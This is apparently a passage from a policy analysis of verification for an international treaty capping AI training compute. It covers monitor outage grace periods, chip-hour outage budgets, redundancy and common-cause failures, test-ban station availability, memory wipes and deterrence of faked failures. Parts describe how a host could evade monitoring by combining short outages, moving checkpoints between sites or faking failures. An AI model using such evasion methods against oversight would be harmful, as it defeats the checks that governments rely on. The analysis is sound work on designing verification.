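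The gap begins when the monitor stops working, which may be long before anyone notices. If inspectors tested one of Cankaya's alarm-only sensors once a month and found it not working, they would have to assume a gap of up to a month. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations. A monitor that regularly reports that it is working removes most of this uncertainty, and for large sites it may be more useful than a longer-lasting sensor.

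### Grace periods by size of site

Drafters would presumably want a safety margin. Suppose they decide that no single gap may be long enough for more than a tenth of a prohibited run. Under a 10²⁴ limit, the grace period would then be 42 minutes for 100,000 chips, seven hours for 10,000, about three days for 1,000 and six months for 16. The fraction is a political choice, much like the number of inspections in the test-ban talks, but whatever fraction they choose, a site ten times as large would get a tenth of the grace period.

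These periods are easy to meet for small clusters. A technician with a spare part could repair a tap at a 1,000-chip site within three days, unless customs delayed the part.

A grace period for repairs hardly makes sense at the largest sites under so low a limit. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a prohibited model before inspectors arrived, even if they left the airport the moment the monitors failed. The treaty would need either backup monitors to prevent a gap in monitoring or a limit on what the chips may do that takes effect as soon as monitoring fails.

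A 10²⁶ limit allows much longer outages. Under the same one-tenth rule, a monitor could be down for about three days at a 100,000-chip site and about a month at a 10,000-chip site. That is close to how quickly nuclear inspectors have replaced equipment when the host cooperated, which would make the limit attractive to negotiators. Whether the limit is safe depends on what a developer can train with 10²⁶ operations.

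### What Anthropic's figures do to the 10²⁶ limit

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic released on December 4, 2026, discloses that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

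So a 29-day gap at one large site would give a developer as skilled as Anthropic enough compute to train a model at or near the 2026 frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would not prohibit most of those models. Anthropic described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 100,000-chip site would reach the lower limit in three days, and the one-tenth rule would allow it a gap of seven hours.

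In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and guesses that a model on the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest training methods. A host that lacks those methods would need more, so 29 days is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary developer. But the IAEA plans for a host that has everything ready, and the two leading AI powers have good reason to do the same in a compute treaty.

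Any fixed grace period also becomes more generous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the training run that takes 29 days now would take about ten days in a year and three days in two years. The MIRI draft would ban most research on better training methods to stop this decline. A treaty without such a ban could define the grace period by a formula tied to the current limit, so that both tighten together. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change.

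Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues in the same Chinese report that rules should depend on what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not just on the size of a single training run. These criteria make sense for regulating models that someone can test, but they don't help with a monitoring gap, because the verifier has no model to test and may not know whether one exists. The verifier can often measure only the number of chips and the length of the gap.

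### Why short gaps add up

Large training runs stop often because hardware breaks, so developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. After an interruption, they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to reload.

Ten three-hour gaps in monitoring are almost as useful to a cheater as one 30-hour gap. Suppose a treaty limited runs to 10²⁴ operations and let any monitor at a 100,000-chip site stay down for six hours at a time. No single gap would be long enough for a prohibited run, but 30 such gaps in a year would total 180 hours, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 26 times the limit.

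The nuclear equivalent of exploiting many short outages is protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of material that eventually add up to enough for a bomb. The IAEA looks for it by balancing the material accounts over a whole period rather than day by day. In computing, Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. Their detection method needs some record of what the chips did. An outage leaves no record, so the verifier can only add up the hours of downtime.

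So a treaty needs an outage budget, the total monitor downtime a site may accumulate in a given period before an inquiry starts. The most useful unit is the chip-hour. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours, whether the host uses 100,000 chips for seven hours or 1,000 chips for a month. A yearly budget of one-tenth of the limit would be 70,000 chip-hours.

The budget is small for a large site. With no backup, a monitor that worked 99.9 percent of the year would leave 100,000 chips uncovered for nearly nine hours. That is 876,000 chip-hours, more than 12 times the budget and enough for 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. To stay within the budget, the monitor would have to work about 99.992 percent of the time, and few single instruments are that dependable outside a laboratory. The budget should therefore count an outage only while no other monitor covers the same chips.

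With a 10²⁶ limit, the same site would be allowed 7 million unmonitored chip-hours a year, equal to 70 hours with the whole site unmonitored. A monitor that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 9 hours a year, well within that allowance.

Budgets for single sites can also add up across a country, since a host can move a checkpoint to another site and continue the run there. If 100 sites each had a budget of 70,000 chip-hours, the total would be enough for 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. A national budget would prevent this, but it would also penalize an honest operator in one city for poor maintenance in another. A host can also save a checkpoint from one year to the next, so a budget of one-tenth of the limit that renews every year would permit a full prohibited run after ten years, or sooner if training methods improve.

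Each outage still needs its own limit, because the verifier adds up the budget only afterward. Without one, the host of a 100,000-chip site under a 10²⁶ limit could leave its monitors off for nearly three days before anyone had a right to ask questions. With a limit of, say, 12 hours per outage, the verifier could demand repairs or send inspectors while the monitors were still off.

### How large is the error without any outages?

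Limiting a monitor's downtime to a few minutes would be pointless if the verifier's accounts were much less precise than that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives one estimate of how precise they could be. It proposes a milder kind of agreement, in which AI companies would shift compute from improving their models to other uses. Each company would log every workload with its chip-hours, classify the workloads, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

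Dean and Larsen don't think that basic version could withstand companies trying to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. Nobody has built such a system, so this figure is more a target than a measurement.

If the 6 percent figure refers to all compute, it is large compared with the gaps discussed so far. For a site with 100,000 chips, 6 percent of a year's work is about 53 million chip-hours, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The verifier would be as uncertain as if every monitor had been off for 22 days. Such a system could not adequately enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations at a large site, whatever the outage budget, since nine hours of downtime there is already too much.

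The agreement that Dean and Larsen have in mind can tolerate the same error. In their example, pacing reduces the share of compute that goes to capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. An error of six percentage points would leave the true share between 14 and 26 percent, still clearly below 66. Outages also matter less, because a monitor that was down for three hours in a two-week reporting period would add about 1 percent to the uncertainty. A treaty that regulates shares of compute can therefore allow much more equipment failure than one that bans training runs above a fixed size.

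The scheme also has a category for idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. One sample disclosure puts idle compute at 7 percent, slightly more than the total estimated error. The category matters here because a host may say that its chips were idle while the monitor was down. A working power meter could support that claim. Without such evidence, the verifier should count the chips as running.

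### What may run while the monitor is down

All the times above assume that the chips keep working at full speed. The treaty could allow this, restrict the chips, or require the host to switch them off.

Letting normal work continue during an outage places no burden on the host, and anything stricter is hard to justify for small clusters. The same policy may also be acceptable at a large site when the failed equipment, such as the recomputation room, only checks records that other instruments are still collecting.

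Restricting the chips would slow training without most customers noticing much. Article VII of the MIRI draft would let the treaty's technical body limit the chips' speed, their numerical precision, or the bandwidth between them. Limiting bandwidth looks the most promising, because training requires chips in different racks to exchange large updates constantly, while a rack that serves a chatbot mostly sends and receives text.

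Suppose that each rack may send only 10 megabytes a second. One full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours to send, and ordinary training exchanges an update every few seconds. But developers have found ways to send less data. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and sent only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters and each step took ten seconds, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending data for every five minutes of computing. Training would be roughly ten times slower, and the 100,000-chip site would need about three days instead of seven hours to reach 10²⁴ operations.

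The slowdown could well be greater, because Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model and its trainers coordinated far fewer machines than a large data center holds. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that any one of several measures, including strict recomputation of outputs, would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI itself was rapidly speeding up the research. An outage lasting days is much shorter than that.

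But the verifier has to be able to confirm the restriction while a monitor is broken. Slow cables with seals on the connectors would probably qualify, but a setting in the host's own software wouldn't. The cables would work best if they were installed before anything failed, and sites that only run finished models could use them permanently. They would mainly hurt services that send a lot of data, such as video generation.

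### The power-off rule

Under the strictest option, also in Article VII, the host must power off chips if the technical body judges that the available methods can't provide sufficient assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved means must then continuously verify that the chips stay off. The draft also mentions on-chip devices that would let the treaty's governing council disable the chips remotely.

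A practical advantage of the rule is that people can stand in for broken instruments as long as the chips are off. An inspector in a data hall can tell whether it is dark and silent, but not whether a running chip is answering questions or training a model.

But it is incomplete as a rule for outages. It depends on a judgment about assurance and gives no number of hours, so a host can't know in advance how long it has to repair a tap. Either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decision, so whichever was the host could keep its chips running during the outage that worried the other side. Within seven hours, the dispute might no longer matter.

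The usual objection to idling chips is cost. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $110 million a day across all its sites, not counting lost customers. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, a single site with 100,000 of them would hold about $3.1 billion of hardware. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million of that.

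Scher and colleagues consider shutting down or destroying the world's AI chips and conclude that the extra safety is not clearly worth the loss, as long as monitoring is feasible. They also want the right to keep using chips to give countries a reason to join. If monitors failed often and every failure meant a shutdown, that incentive would soon weaken.

The objection is much weaker if monitors are reliable. A monitor that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for nine hours a year. Switching the site off for those hours would cost less than $1 million in idle hardware, which is small next to a $3 billion investment. At 99 percent, the cost would rise to about $8 million. Abrupt shutdowns would still disrupt customers, particularly hospitals or banks that depend on the service, unless the operator could move their work to another site. The calculation also assumes that the chips can restart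 as soon as the monitor works again, which may be optimistic.

### Checks before restart

Switching the chips off stops the gap from growing, but the verifier still won't know what happened before the shutdown or what the host kept. Before a site returns to normal work, inspectors would want to test the repaired monitor, preferably with work known to be training, as Kimpson did. They would also want to compare the chips with the register and check the seals. Finally, they would replay some work from just before and after the gap, since an innocent host should have ordinary records right up to the moment of failure.

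None of this would find a saved checkpoint. The verifier would instead have to make sure that nothing from the gap survived in the machines' memory. One method is to fill the memory with random data and then ask for all of it back. A machine still holding other data wouldn't have room for all the random data, so it couldn't return it perfectly. After this check, the operator could reload the approved models from a trusted store.

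In an initial test, the engineering firm Amodo tried wiping a rack. The wipe took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The saved training state of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, so several copies could have survived. The method can't currently show that a rack has been fully erased.

The wipe time could improve quickly. Amodo's results suggest that wiping a rack would take about 43 minutes if it contained no solid-state drives. Operators could keep the drives in a separate part of the building, where the verifier would check them in another way. At a site with 100,000 chips in racks of 64, inspectors would have to clear about 1,560 racks. With equipment to wipe 50 at a time, they would need a month at 24 hours per rack and about a day at 43 minutes.

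Slow restarts would also make many short failures more expensive than one long one. If every gap required a one-day wipe, even with all the racks done at once, a dozen ten-minute failures in a year would idle the site for 12 days and waste about $25 million of hardware time. One 12-hour failure would cost about $3 million. Hosts would care much more about how often their monitors fail than about how long each repair takes. Treaty drafters would need to reserve the full wipe for gaps long enough for a host to exploit.

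A reliable wipe could also allow a looser outage budget. If no data from a gap survives, a later gap can't continue the same training run, so the verifier could judge each gap separately. This holds only if cameras and seals covered the exits throughout the outage. Otherwise, someone could have carried out a drive with a checkpoint on it before the wipe began.

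## How much redundancy is enough?

Two monitors are probably enough for most sites, if they rarely fail together. A third barely reduces downtime, but it helps the verifier work out which monitor is wrong when two disagree. At the largest sites, the number of monitors matters less than what they have in common, such as a power supply, a software bug or a host that refuses repairs.

### What a second monitor adds

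A monitor that works 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a second monitor is equally reliable and the two fail independently, they are down together for 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Real failures are seldom all independent. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as a power cut, that disables several monitors together. Let *q* be the share of time in which one monitor is down, and β the share of that downtime that comes from common causes. The share of time in which both are down is then roughly

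β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)²

If β is 5 percent, the pair is down together for more than two hours a year, about 11 times as long as before.

| Monitors, each 99.5% available | Joint downtime a year, all failures independent | Joint downtime a year, 5% from common causes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| Two | 13 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Three | 4 seconds | 2 hours 11 minutes |

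When common causes are included, adding a third monitor reduces the time with no monitor working by only 12 minutes a year. With two monitors, reducing β, the share of outages that have a common cause, from 5 percent to 1 percent would reduce that time by an hour and three-quarters a year.

Whether two hours is too long depends on the outage budget. Under the one-tenth rule from the previous section, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unmonitored for 70 hours a year if the treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A single monitor with 99.5 percent availability would meet that budget. A limit of 10²⁵ would allow seven hours, which is enough for an ordinary pair of monitors. A limit of 10²⁴ would allow 42 minutes, and the pair would meet it only if common causes produced no more than about 1 percent of each monitor's downtime.

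These are averages, and common-cause failures are rare but long. Suppose that each monitor fails twice a year for 22 hours at a time. If one failure in 20 disables both monitors, a shared failure will leave the site unmonitored for 22 hours about once a decade. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform three times the 10²⁴ operations that the strictest limit allows. A treaty therefore needs a plan for long gaps even if the average seems acceptable.

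Faster repairs help more than adding a third monitor. If technicians with spare parts on site cut each repair from 22 hours to four, both monitors are down at the same time for only about 24 minutes a year, even if 5 percent of faults have a common cause that affects both. This assumes that technicians can fix a common cause as quickly as any other fault. They can replace a burned-out power supply in four hours, but the fault that made the IAEA's cameras lose the date took about two years to explain.

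The repair deadline should run from when the first monitor fails. For about 87 hours a year, one monitor in the pair is down and the other has no backup. The verifier loses no data in those hours, but there will be a gap if the second monitor fails before the first is repaired.

### What backup does to alerts

A second monitor also changes how many alerts the verifier receives, and the effect depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that each monitor detects 90 percent of violations, has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, and works 99.5 percent of the time. If the monitors err and fail independently, the rules compare as follows:

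| Rule for raising an alert | Violations detected while all monitors work | False-alarm probability per check | Time a year in which the rule can't produce an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90% | 1% | 44 hours |
| Either of two | 99% | 2% | 13 minutes |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% | 87 hours |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.03% | 39 minutes |

With two monitors, acting on an alarm from either one catches more violations but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but the pair then stops working whenever either monitor fails. The pair is down for twice as long as a single monitor would be, so adding the second monitor reduces coverage.

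The usual engineering compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which any two of three monitors can raise the alert. It does well in every column, and it still works when one monitor has failed. A treaty could improve it further by letting either of the remaining two monitors raise an alert alone until the third is back. That would mean more false alarms for a few hours but no loss of coverage. This fallback works only if the verifier knows which monitors are working, so it wouldn't suit sensors that send nothing except alarms.

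The table overstates how well all the combined rules work, because voting removes random errors but not shared ones, and similar monitors tend to make the same mistakes. Three copies of the monitor with the flawed reference in Kimpson's experiment would have given identical results and missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. Likewise, an unrecorded software update would set off the same false alarm in three copies of a replay check.

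Voting among monitors is also harder in a treaty than in an aircraft or a reactor, because the monitors belong to rivals. If the host, the verifier and a third party each supply one monitor, a majority rule would let the host and the third party outvote the verifier. No verifier would accept that in a serious case. Cankaya's design avoids this problem in the isolated computing room by releasing a result only if all the clusters agree. Three clusters that are each available 99.5 percent of the time would all be working only 98.5 percent of the time, so the room would be out of action for more than five days a year. That is tolerable because the records can wait until the room reopens.

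Unanimity would be a bad rule for a tap because its alerts can't wait. Two matching alerts could go straight to an analyst, while a single alert would go through the cheaper automatic checks first. The vote would determine how urgently an alert is reviewed, but would never be grounds for dismissing it.

### Two methods that fail differently

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between duplicating a device and adding a different one. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary says that a similar device may back up a camera or seal for redundancy. The standard is higher for a dual system, in which two devices must cover every plausible route for diverting material, work independently, and have no common way of failing or being tampered with. The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance.

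The glossary mentions that an interruption in a facility's lighting can spoil a surveillance result. If the lights went out, two cameras in the same hall would both lose the picture, but a seal would still work because it doesn't need light.

The IAEA normally uses dual systems where nuclear material is difficult to verify again, as in the closed fuel casks discussed earlier. A compute treaty should follow the same principle. Past computing is nearly always difficult to verify again, so a large data center would need dual coverage almost everywhere.

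Under the glossary's scoring rule, a dual system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data agree with the operator's declarations, and there is no sign of tampering. If one device fails, inspectors have to follow up, even if the other kept working. A second device therefore adds confidence, but if each is available 99.5 percent of the time, the host would face a follow-up for 87 hours of downtime a year, rather than 44 with one device.

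A compute treaty could soften this by treating coverage and repair separately. If one monitor failed while the other kept working, the outage would not count as a gap, but the failed monitor would still be subject to a repair deadline. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still recommends dual measures for material that is hard to verify, but its shorter entry no longer explicitly bans common failure modes. A treaty should include that ban, because otherwise two identical taps on one power strip could satisfy the rule.

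### What the test-ban stations achieve

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban has published availability standards and results for years, which makes it the best evidence on whether states meet such standards. The CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on IMS operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 October 2015* puts the data-availability requirement at 95 to 98 percent, depending on the type of station. *Enhancing Operational Excellence* gives 95 percent for radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 98 percent for the others. A station that just meets the 98 percent standard loses about a week of data a year.

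The results for 2014 come from Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues (2015), in *Operation of International Monitoring System Network*, and those for 2024 from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Network | Required | Achieved in 2014 | Achieved in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.70% | 87.82% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% | 86.07% | 84.14% |
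| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 98% | 88.78% | 84.52% |
| Infrasound (low-frequency sound in air) | 98% | 97.68% | 97.54% |
| Radioactive particles | 95% | 83.01% | 95.53% |
| Radioactive noble gases | 95% | 75.06% | 87.32% |

No network met its requirement in 2014, and only one did in 2024. The radionuclide networks improved greatly over the decade, while the primary seismic network lost almost eight percentage points. At 87.82 percent, the average primary seismic station had no usable data for 44 days of the year.

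Most stations work very well, but a few are down for months, which the averages don't show. Sid Ahmed reports in *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* that about 73 percent of primary seismic stations have met the 98 percent standard fairly steadily since 2013. If that share still held in 2024, the remaining quarter of the stations must have averaged about 60 percent or less.

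Sid Ahmed attributes the most data loss at the primary seismic stations to issues with the host country, which are few but take long discussions to resolve. Equipment problems come second, mainly with power, sensors and data recording. For a compute treaty, the role of the host is the most important finding in the test-ban record. The host is a common cause of failure for every instrument on its territory, so adding a backup monitor there doesn't help when the host delays a permit or a visa.

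Slow repairs also lower the averages. In 2025 the CTBTO was preparing to repair an undersea cable at its Diego Garcia station, with the repair planned for 2026. The hydroacoustic network has only 11 stations, so one station that sends no data lowers the average by about nine percentage points. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists 18 urgent purchases for stations that could no longer do their job or were at risk of reaching that point.

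The same report gives two availability figures for the network that carries the stations' data to Vienna. Availability in 2025 was 96.6 percent against a target of 99.5 percent, or 99.60 percent excluding sites with long power cuts and maintenance work. The first figure shows how much data failed to arrive on time, and is equivalent to 12 days of outage a year, compared with 35 hours for the second. The second is a fair basis for judging the contractor that runs the links, who can't prevent a power cut at a remote station. A compute treaty should require both figures to be published, but only the first should be used to calculate gaps.

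Nikolova and colleagues describe another rule worth copying. Since 2013, data have not counted as available if the sensor gave no input or the signal was constant. Samples from the radionuclide stations count only after analysts have reviewed them. A treaty monitor that sends an uninterrupted stream of meaningless readings should likewise count as down.

Missing the standard has practical consequences rather than legal ones. CTBTO (2024) lists low data availability and a lack of spare components among the factors that lead the organization to upgrade or rebuild a station.

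The test-ban network can tolerate these losses because its stations back one another up over long distances. In a chapter on the infrasound network, Marty reports that before the treaty, experts variously estimated that it would take from 20 to 120 stations to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. They settled on 60. Later models indicated that at least two stations would detect any larger explosion at any time. Marty suggests using maps of current coverage to decide which broken station to repair first.

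Monitors at one data center can't back up those at another, because a tap in Texas records nothing about a data center in Nevada. Each site therefore needs its own redundancy. A compute treaty that copied the 98 percent uptime standard for single monitors would allow each one 175 hours of downtime a year. At a large site, that would be acceptable only with a good backup.

### How independent are six layers of verification?

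*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a much broader kind of redundancy. It describes six layers of verification, calls them largely independent, and argues that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips make of their own work | The site, and the host's control over repairs |
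| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The site, and trusted computers that analyze the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings | The site, and trusted computers that analyze the data |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff who come forward | The host's workforce |
| Interviews | Staff whom inspectors question | The host's workforce |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Few links to the site's equipment |

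The layers are independent in that they use different kinds of evidence, so a cheater who has falsified a chip's logs still has to explain the power readings. But the layers are much less independent when something breaks. A fire, a flood, a fault in the building's electrical system or a host that locked out the repair crew could disable all three technical layers at once. Taps and analog sensors both depend on trusted computers to check the declared work, so one bug in the replay software could affect both.

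The two staff-based layers share a different weakness. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether the same people can lie convincingly. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation. If they were independent, together they would expose 66 percent of violations. But if the host used a small, carefully chosen team that defeated both staff-based layers, only the 30 percent chance from intelligence would remain.

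The human layers are also slow. A whistleblower may come forward months after a prohibited run. That prospect helps deter cheating, but it doesn't show the verifier what 100,000 chips are doing now. The human layers raise the chance of discovering a violation that took place during an outage, but they can't replace a monitor while it is down.

For outages, the six layers are probably closer to three: the equipment at the site, the people who work there, and foreign intelligence. The paper predicts that cheaters could get around the technical layers until developers have made substantial progress, and it describes the human layers as easier to start but of unclear effectiveness. A treaty signed soon would therefore have less redundancy than six independent layers would provide.

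Designers can look for shared weaknesses before those weaknesses cause a failure. *A Design Methodology for Unattended Monitoring Systems* (Smith and DeLand, 2000) adapts methods from reactor safety and physical security to design monitoring systems for nuclear stores. An engineer maps the routes someone could use to remove material, studies how each part of the facility could fail, builds fault trees for the most significant scenarios, and only then places the sensors. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and traces the combinations of failures that could lead to it. For a data center, the starting event could be "no usable data from this row of racks." If a single failure is enough to cause that event, it is a common cause and the designer has to remove it.

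### Separate makers, batteries, storage and spares

Monitors from different makers are less likely to share a bug. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several very simple devices with separate supply chains, which would all calculate the hashes and check each other's results. A disagreement between two devices doesn't show which one is wrong, but if there are three, the odd one out is the first suspect. Separate sourcing also addresses the distrust Cankaya expects, since he assumes that no party will trust a chip it didn't make.

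But using separate manufacturers doesn't help if they all work from the same flawed specification. A second manufacturer could easily have followed the IAEA's camera specifications and built a camera with the same weakness to radiation. At least one backup should therefore measure something different, such as power use.

Power deserves the most attention, because Marty found that power problems accounted for half of the infrasound network's downtime. The CTBTO responded by moving less important equipment to separate power supplies and starting projects to report the condition of power systems and test backup power regularly. Some of its stations have no reliable grid nearby and rely on solar panels and batteries.

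In a data center, the monitors should draw power from the same protected supply as the chips they cover. On an ordinary circuit, they could lose power while the chips kept running on the site's generators. Sharing a supply makes the monitors less independent, but a power cut that also stops the chips leaves nothing to monitor. Adding a small battery ensures that the monitor stops last. If a tap and its storage use 500 watts, 12 hours of backup take 6 kilowatt-hours, about a tenth of the capacity of an electric car's battery.

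Local storage, which the IAEA's newer instruments already have, protects against data loss when a connection fails. It would be cheap for a tap because hashes take up little space. A billion hashes of 32 bytes each come to 32 gigabytes, so a tap that produced a billion a day could store 100 days' worth on one ordinary 4-terabyte drive. A second drive holding a copy would protect against the failure of the first.

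Stored data still arrive late, as they did from the Russian stations in 2019. Under a 10²⁴ limit, a week's delay at a large site could mean the verifier learns of a prohibited run only after it has finished. The treaty should therefore set separate limits on how long data may be delayed and how long a monitor may be down.

Spares have to be kept on site, because otherwise repairs will have to wait for customs. Marty says that test-ban stations must always have spare equipment available, especially for the parts they can't work without. A site with 500 monitors that each fail twice a year will have 1,000 failures a year. If a quarter of those require a new device and deliveries take a month, the site would use about 21 spares between deliveries, and a stock of 32 would be enough 99 times out of 100. That stock adds about 6 percent to the number of devices, compared with 100 percent for a complete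 second set.

Someone has to guard the spares, because a device left unwatched for a year can no longer be trusted. Seals and a camera on the storeroom would help. The host could also pick a few spares at random and take them apart, which would discourage the verifier from hiding anything in any of them.

### What one percent of the hardware cost would buy

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These figures are limits rather than price estimates, and no prices for a treaty-grade tap seem to have been published.

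The condition sets a budget. At the price used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s holds about $3.1 billion of hardware, so a 1 percent ceiling allows $31 million and a 10 percent ceiling allows $310 million, or about $2,500 and $25,000 per eight-chip server. If the treaty required three of everything, each set could cost at most about $830 per server under the lower ceiling and $8,300 under the higher one. That sum would have to cover the device, its cables and battery, and a share of the gateway and the isolated computing room. The higher sum looks comfortable, but the lower one looks tight for equipment that rival states have to build in small numbers from separate supply chains.

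Whether a second set of monitors is worth buying depends on what an outage costs the host. Suppose the treaty makes the host switch off any chips that no monitor covers. Idle hardware at this site wastes about $88,000 an hour if the chips last four years. With single monitors at 99.5 percent availability, the shutdowns would cost $3.9 million a year. If 5 percent of monitor failures were common-cause, a second set would reduce that to about $0.2 million, saving nearly $15 million over four years. It would pay for itself if it cost less than about 0.5 percent of the hardware's price, even without counting lost customers.

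A third set would save only about $17,000 a year in idle time. It would be useful mainly for resolving disagreements and false alarms, especially at the taps, where evidence can't be recreated. A sensible plan would be to buy three hashing devices for each tap, two power meters, and no duplicates for equipment that can wait for repairs.

Purchase prices also leave out most of the long-term cost. The CTBTO had total resources of about $3.1 billion from 1997 through 2025, and only about 18 percent went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations. Much of the rest paid for operating the system, analyzing its data and preparing for inspections. Maintenance should be cheaper for data centers because they are easier to reach than stations in Antarctica, but if a treaty budgets only for buying devices, some will probably break and not be repaired.

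Who pays for maintenance also matters. Host states pay the running costs of the auxiliary seismic stations, and Sid Ahmed finds that equipment failures there cause much more data loss than at the primary stations, partly because of financial constraints. A rich host could afford to maintain a rival's monitors but might not want to. A shared maintenance fund would avoid relying on the host's willingness to pay.

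### Does every extra device make the host less secure?

Hosts have a good reason to resist redundancy, because each additional device from a rival is another way secrets could leak. If each foreign device has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of three devices is flawed is almost 3 percent. This risk grows with the number of devices, just as the risk of a false alarm does when any monitor can raise an alert.

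Extra monitors also mean more repair visits, since two monitors have twice as many failures as one and each repair may bring a foreign technician into the data hall. Cankaya suggests that the host could require teams of inspectors with diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Simpler devices that the host's own staff can replace on camera would avoid many of these visits.

The risk grows more slowly than the number of devices, for two reasons. A monitor the host built adds little danger of foreign espionage, so a set of three may contain only two foreign devices. And in Cankaya's design, the host receives a copy of everything a tap sends out, so it can recalculate the hashes and catch any hidden message. If all the taps at a site use the same guarded exit, a second tap doesn't open a new route out of the building.

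That exit is also a single point of failure, because a broken gateway cuts off data from every tap behind it. One exit is best for the host's security, but the verifier would get better coverage from two. Storing the data locally is probably the best compromise, because a broken gateway would then delay them without losing them.

The least intrusive backup is one that has no access to the data, such as a power meter. A meter reveals far less about customers than a copy of their traffic would, but it can't reliably show what busy chips were doing. It may be enough at a site with 1,000 chips, where a short gap in monitoring is harmless. At a site with 100,000 chips and a low limit on training, the verifier would need a second tap.

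A host that still considers the second tap too dangerous could offer to switch off its chips whenever the first tap fails. At the largest site in these examples, the idle hardware would cost about $3.9 million a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of its original cost. Some military sites might be willing to pay that to keep one more foreign device out of the building.

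## How can a treaty keep faked failures from paying?

A treaty can remove the benefit of faking a failure without anyone having to prove that a particular failure was faked. The best rules require chips to stop running whenever nobody can monitor them, and require an audit after every real gap in monitoring. Lab examinations and statistics can identify suspicious failures, but they rarely establish what the host intended. The rules must also restrain the verifier, which would gain from any fault that shuts down a rival's data center.

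### What an excuse is worth

The attribution problem that Cankaya describes, that a failed check doesn't reveal its own cause, weakens deterrence. The designs take the idea of a covert adversary from Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography, where cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain

A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. But a cheater with a believable excuse can survive being caught. The condition then becomes

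chance of detection × chance that the verifier rejects the excuse × penalty > gain

If monitors notice 80 percent of violations, the verifier has to reject this share of cheaters' excuses:

| Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Excuses the verifier must reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100%, so deterrence fails |
| 2 | More than 63% |
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 10 | More than 13% |

The harsher the penalty for faking a failure, the more proof a government will want before imposing it. A huge penalty would therefore probably lead the verifier to accept more excuses.

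In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. If one catches the other advancing in secret, it restarts its own program. With Gan's illustrative numbers, monitoring deters a secret advance if the chance of exposing the advance in time is about 32 percent. But the model assumes that every finding is true and that the other country believes it.

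Suppose instead that the verifier dismisses half of all true findings as accidents. Deterrence then requires twice as much monitoring, enough to produce 0.064 findings a month instead of 0.032. The two countries would pay for only enough monitoring to produce 0.056, so the agreement fails from the start. It would fail whenever the verifier dismissed more than about 43 percent of true findings.

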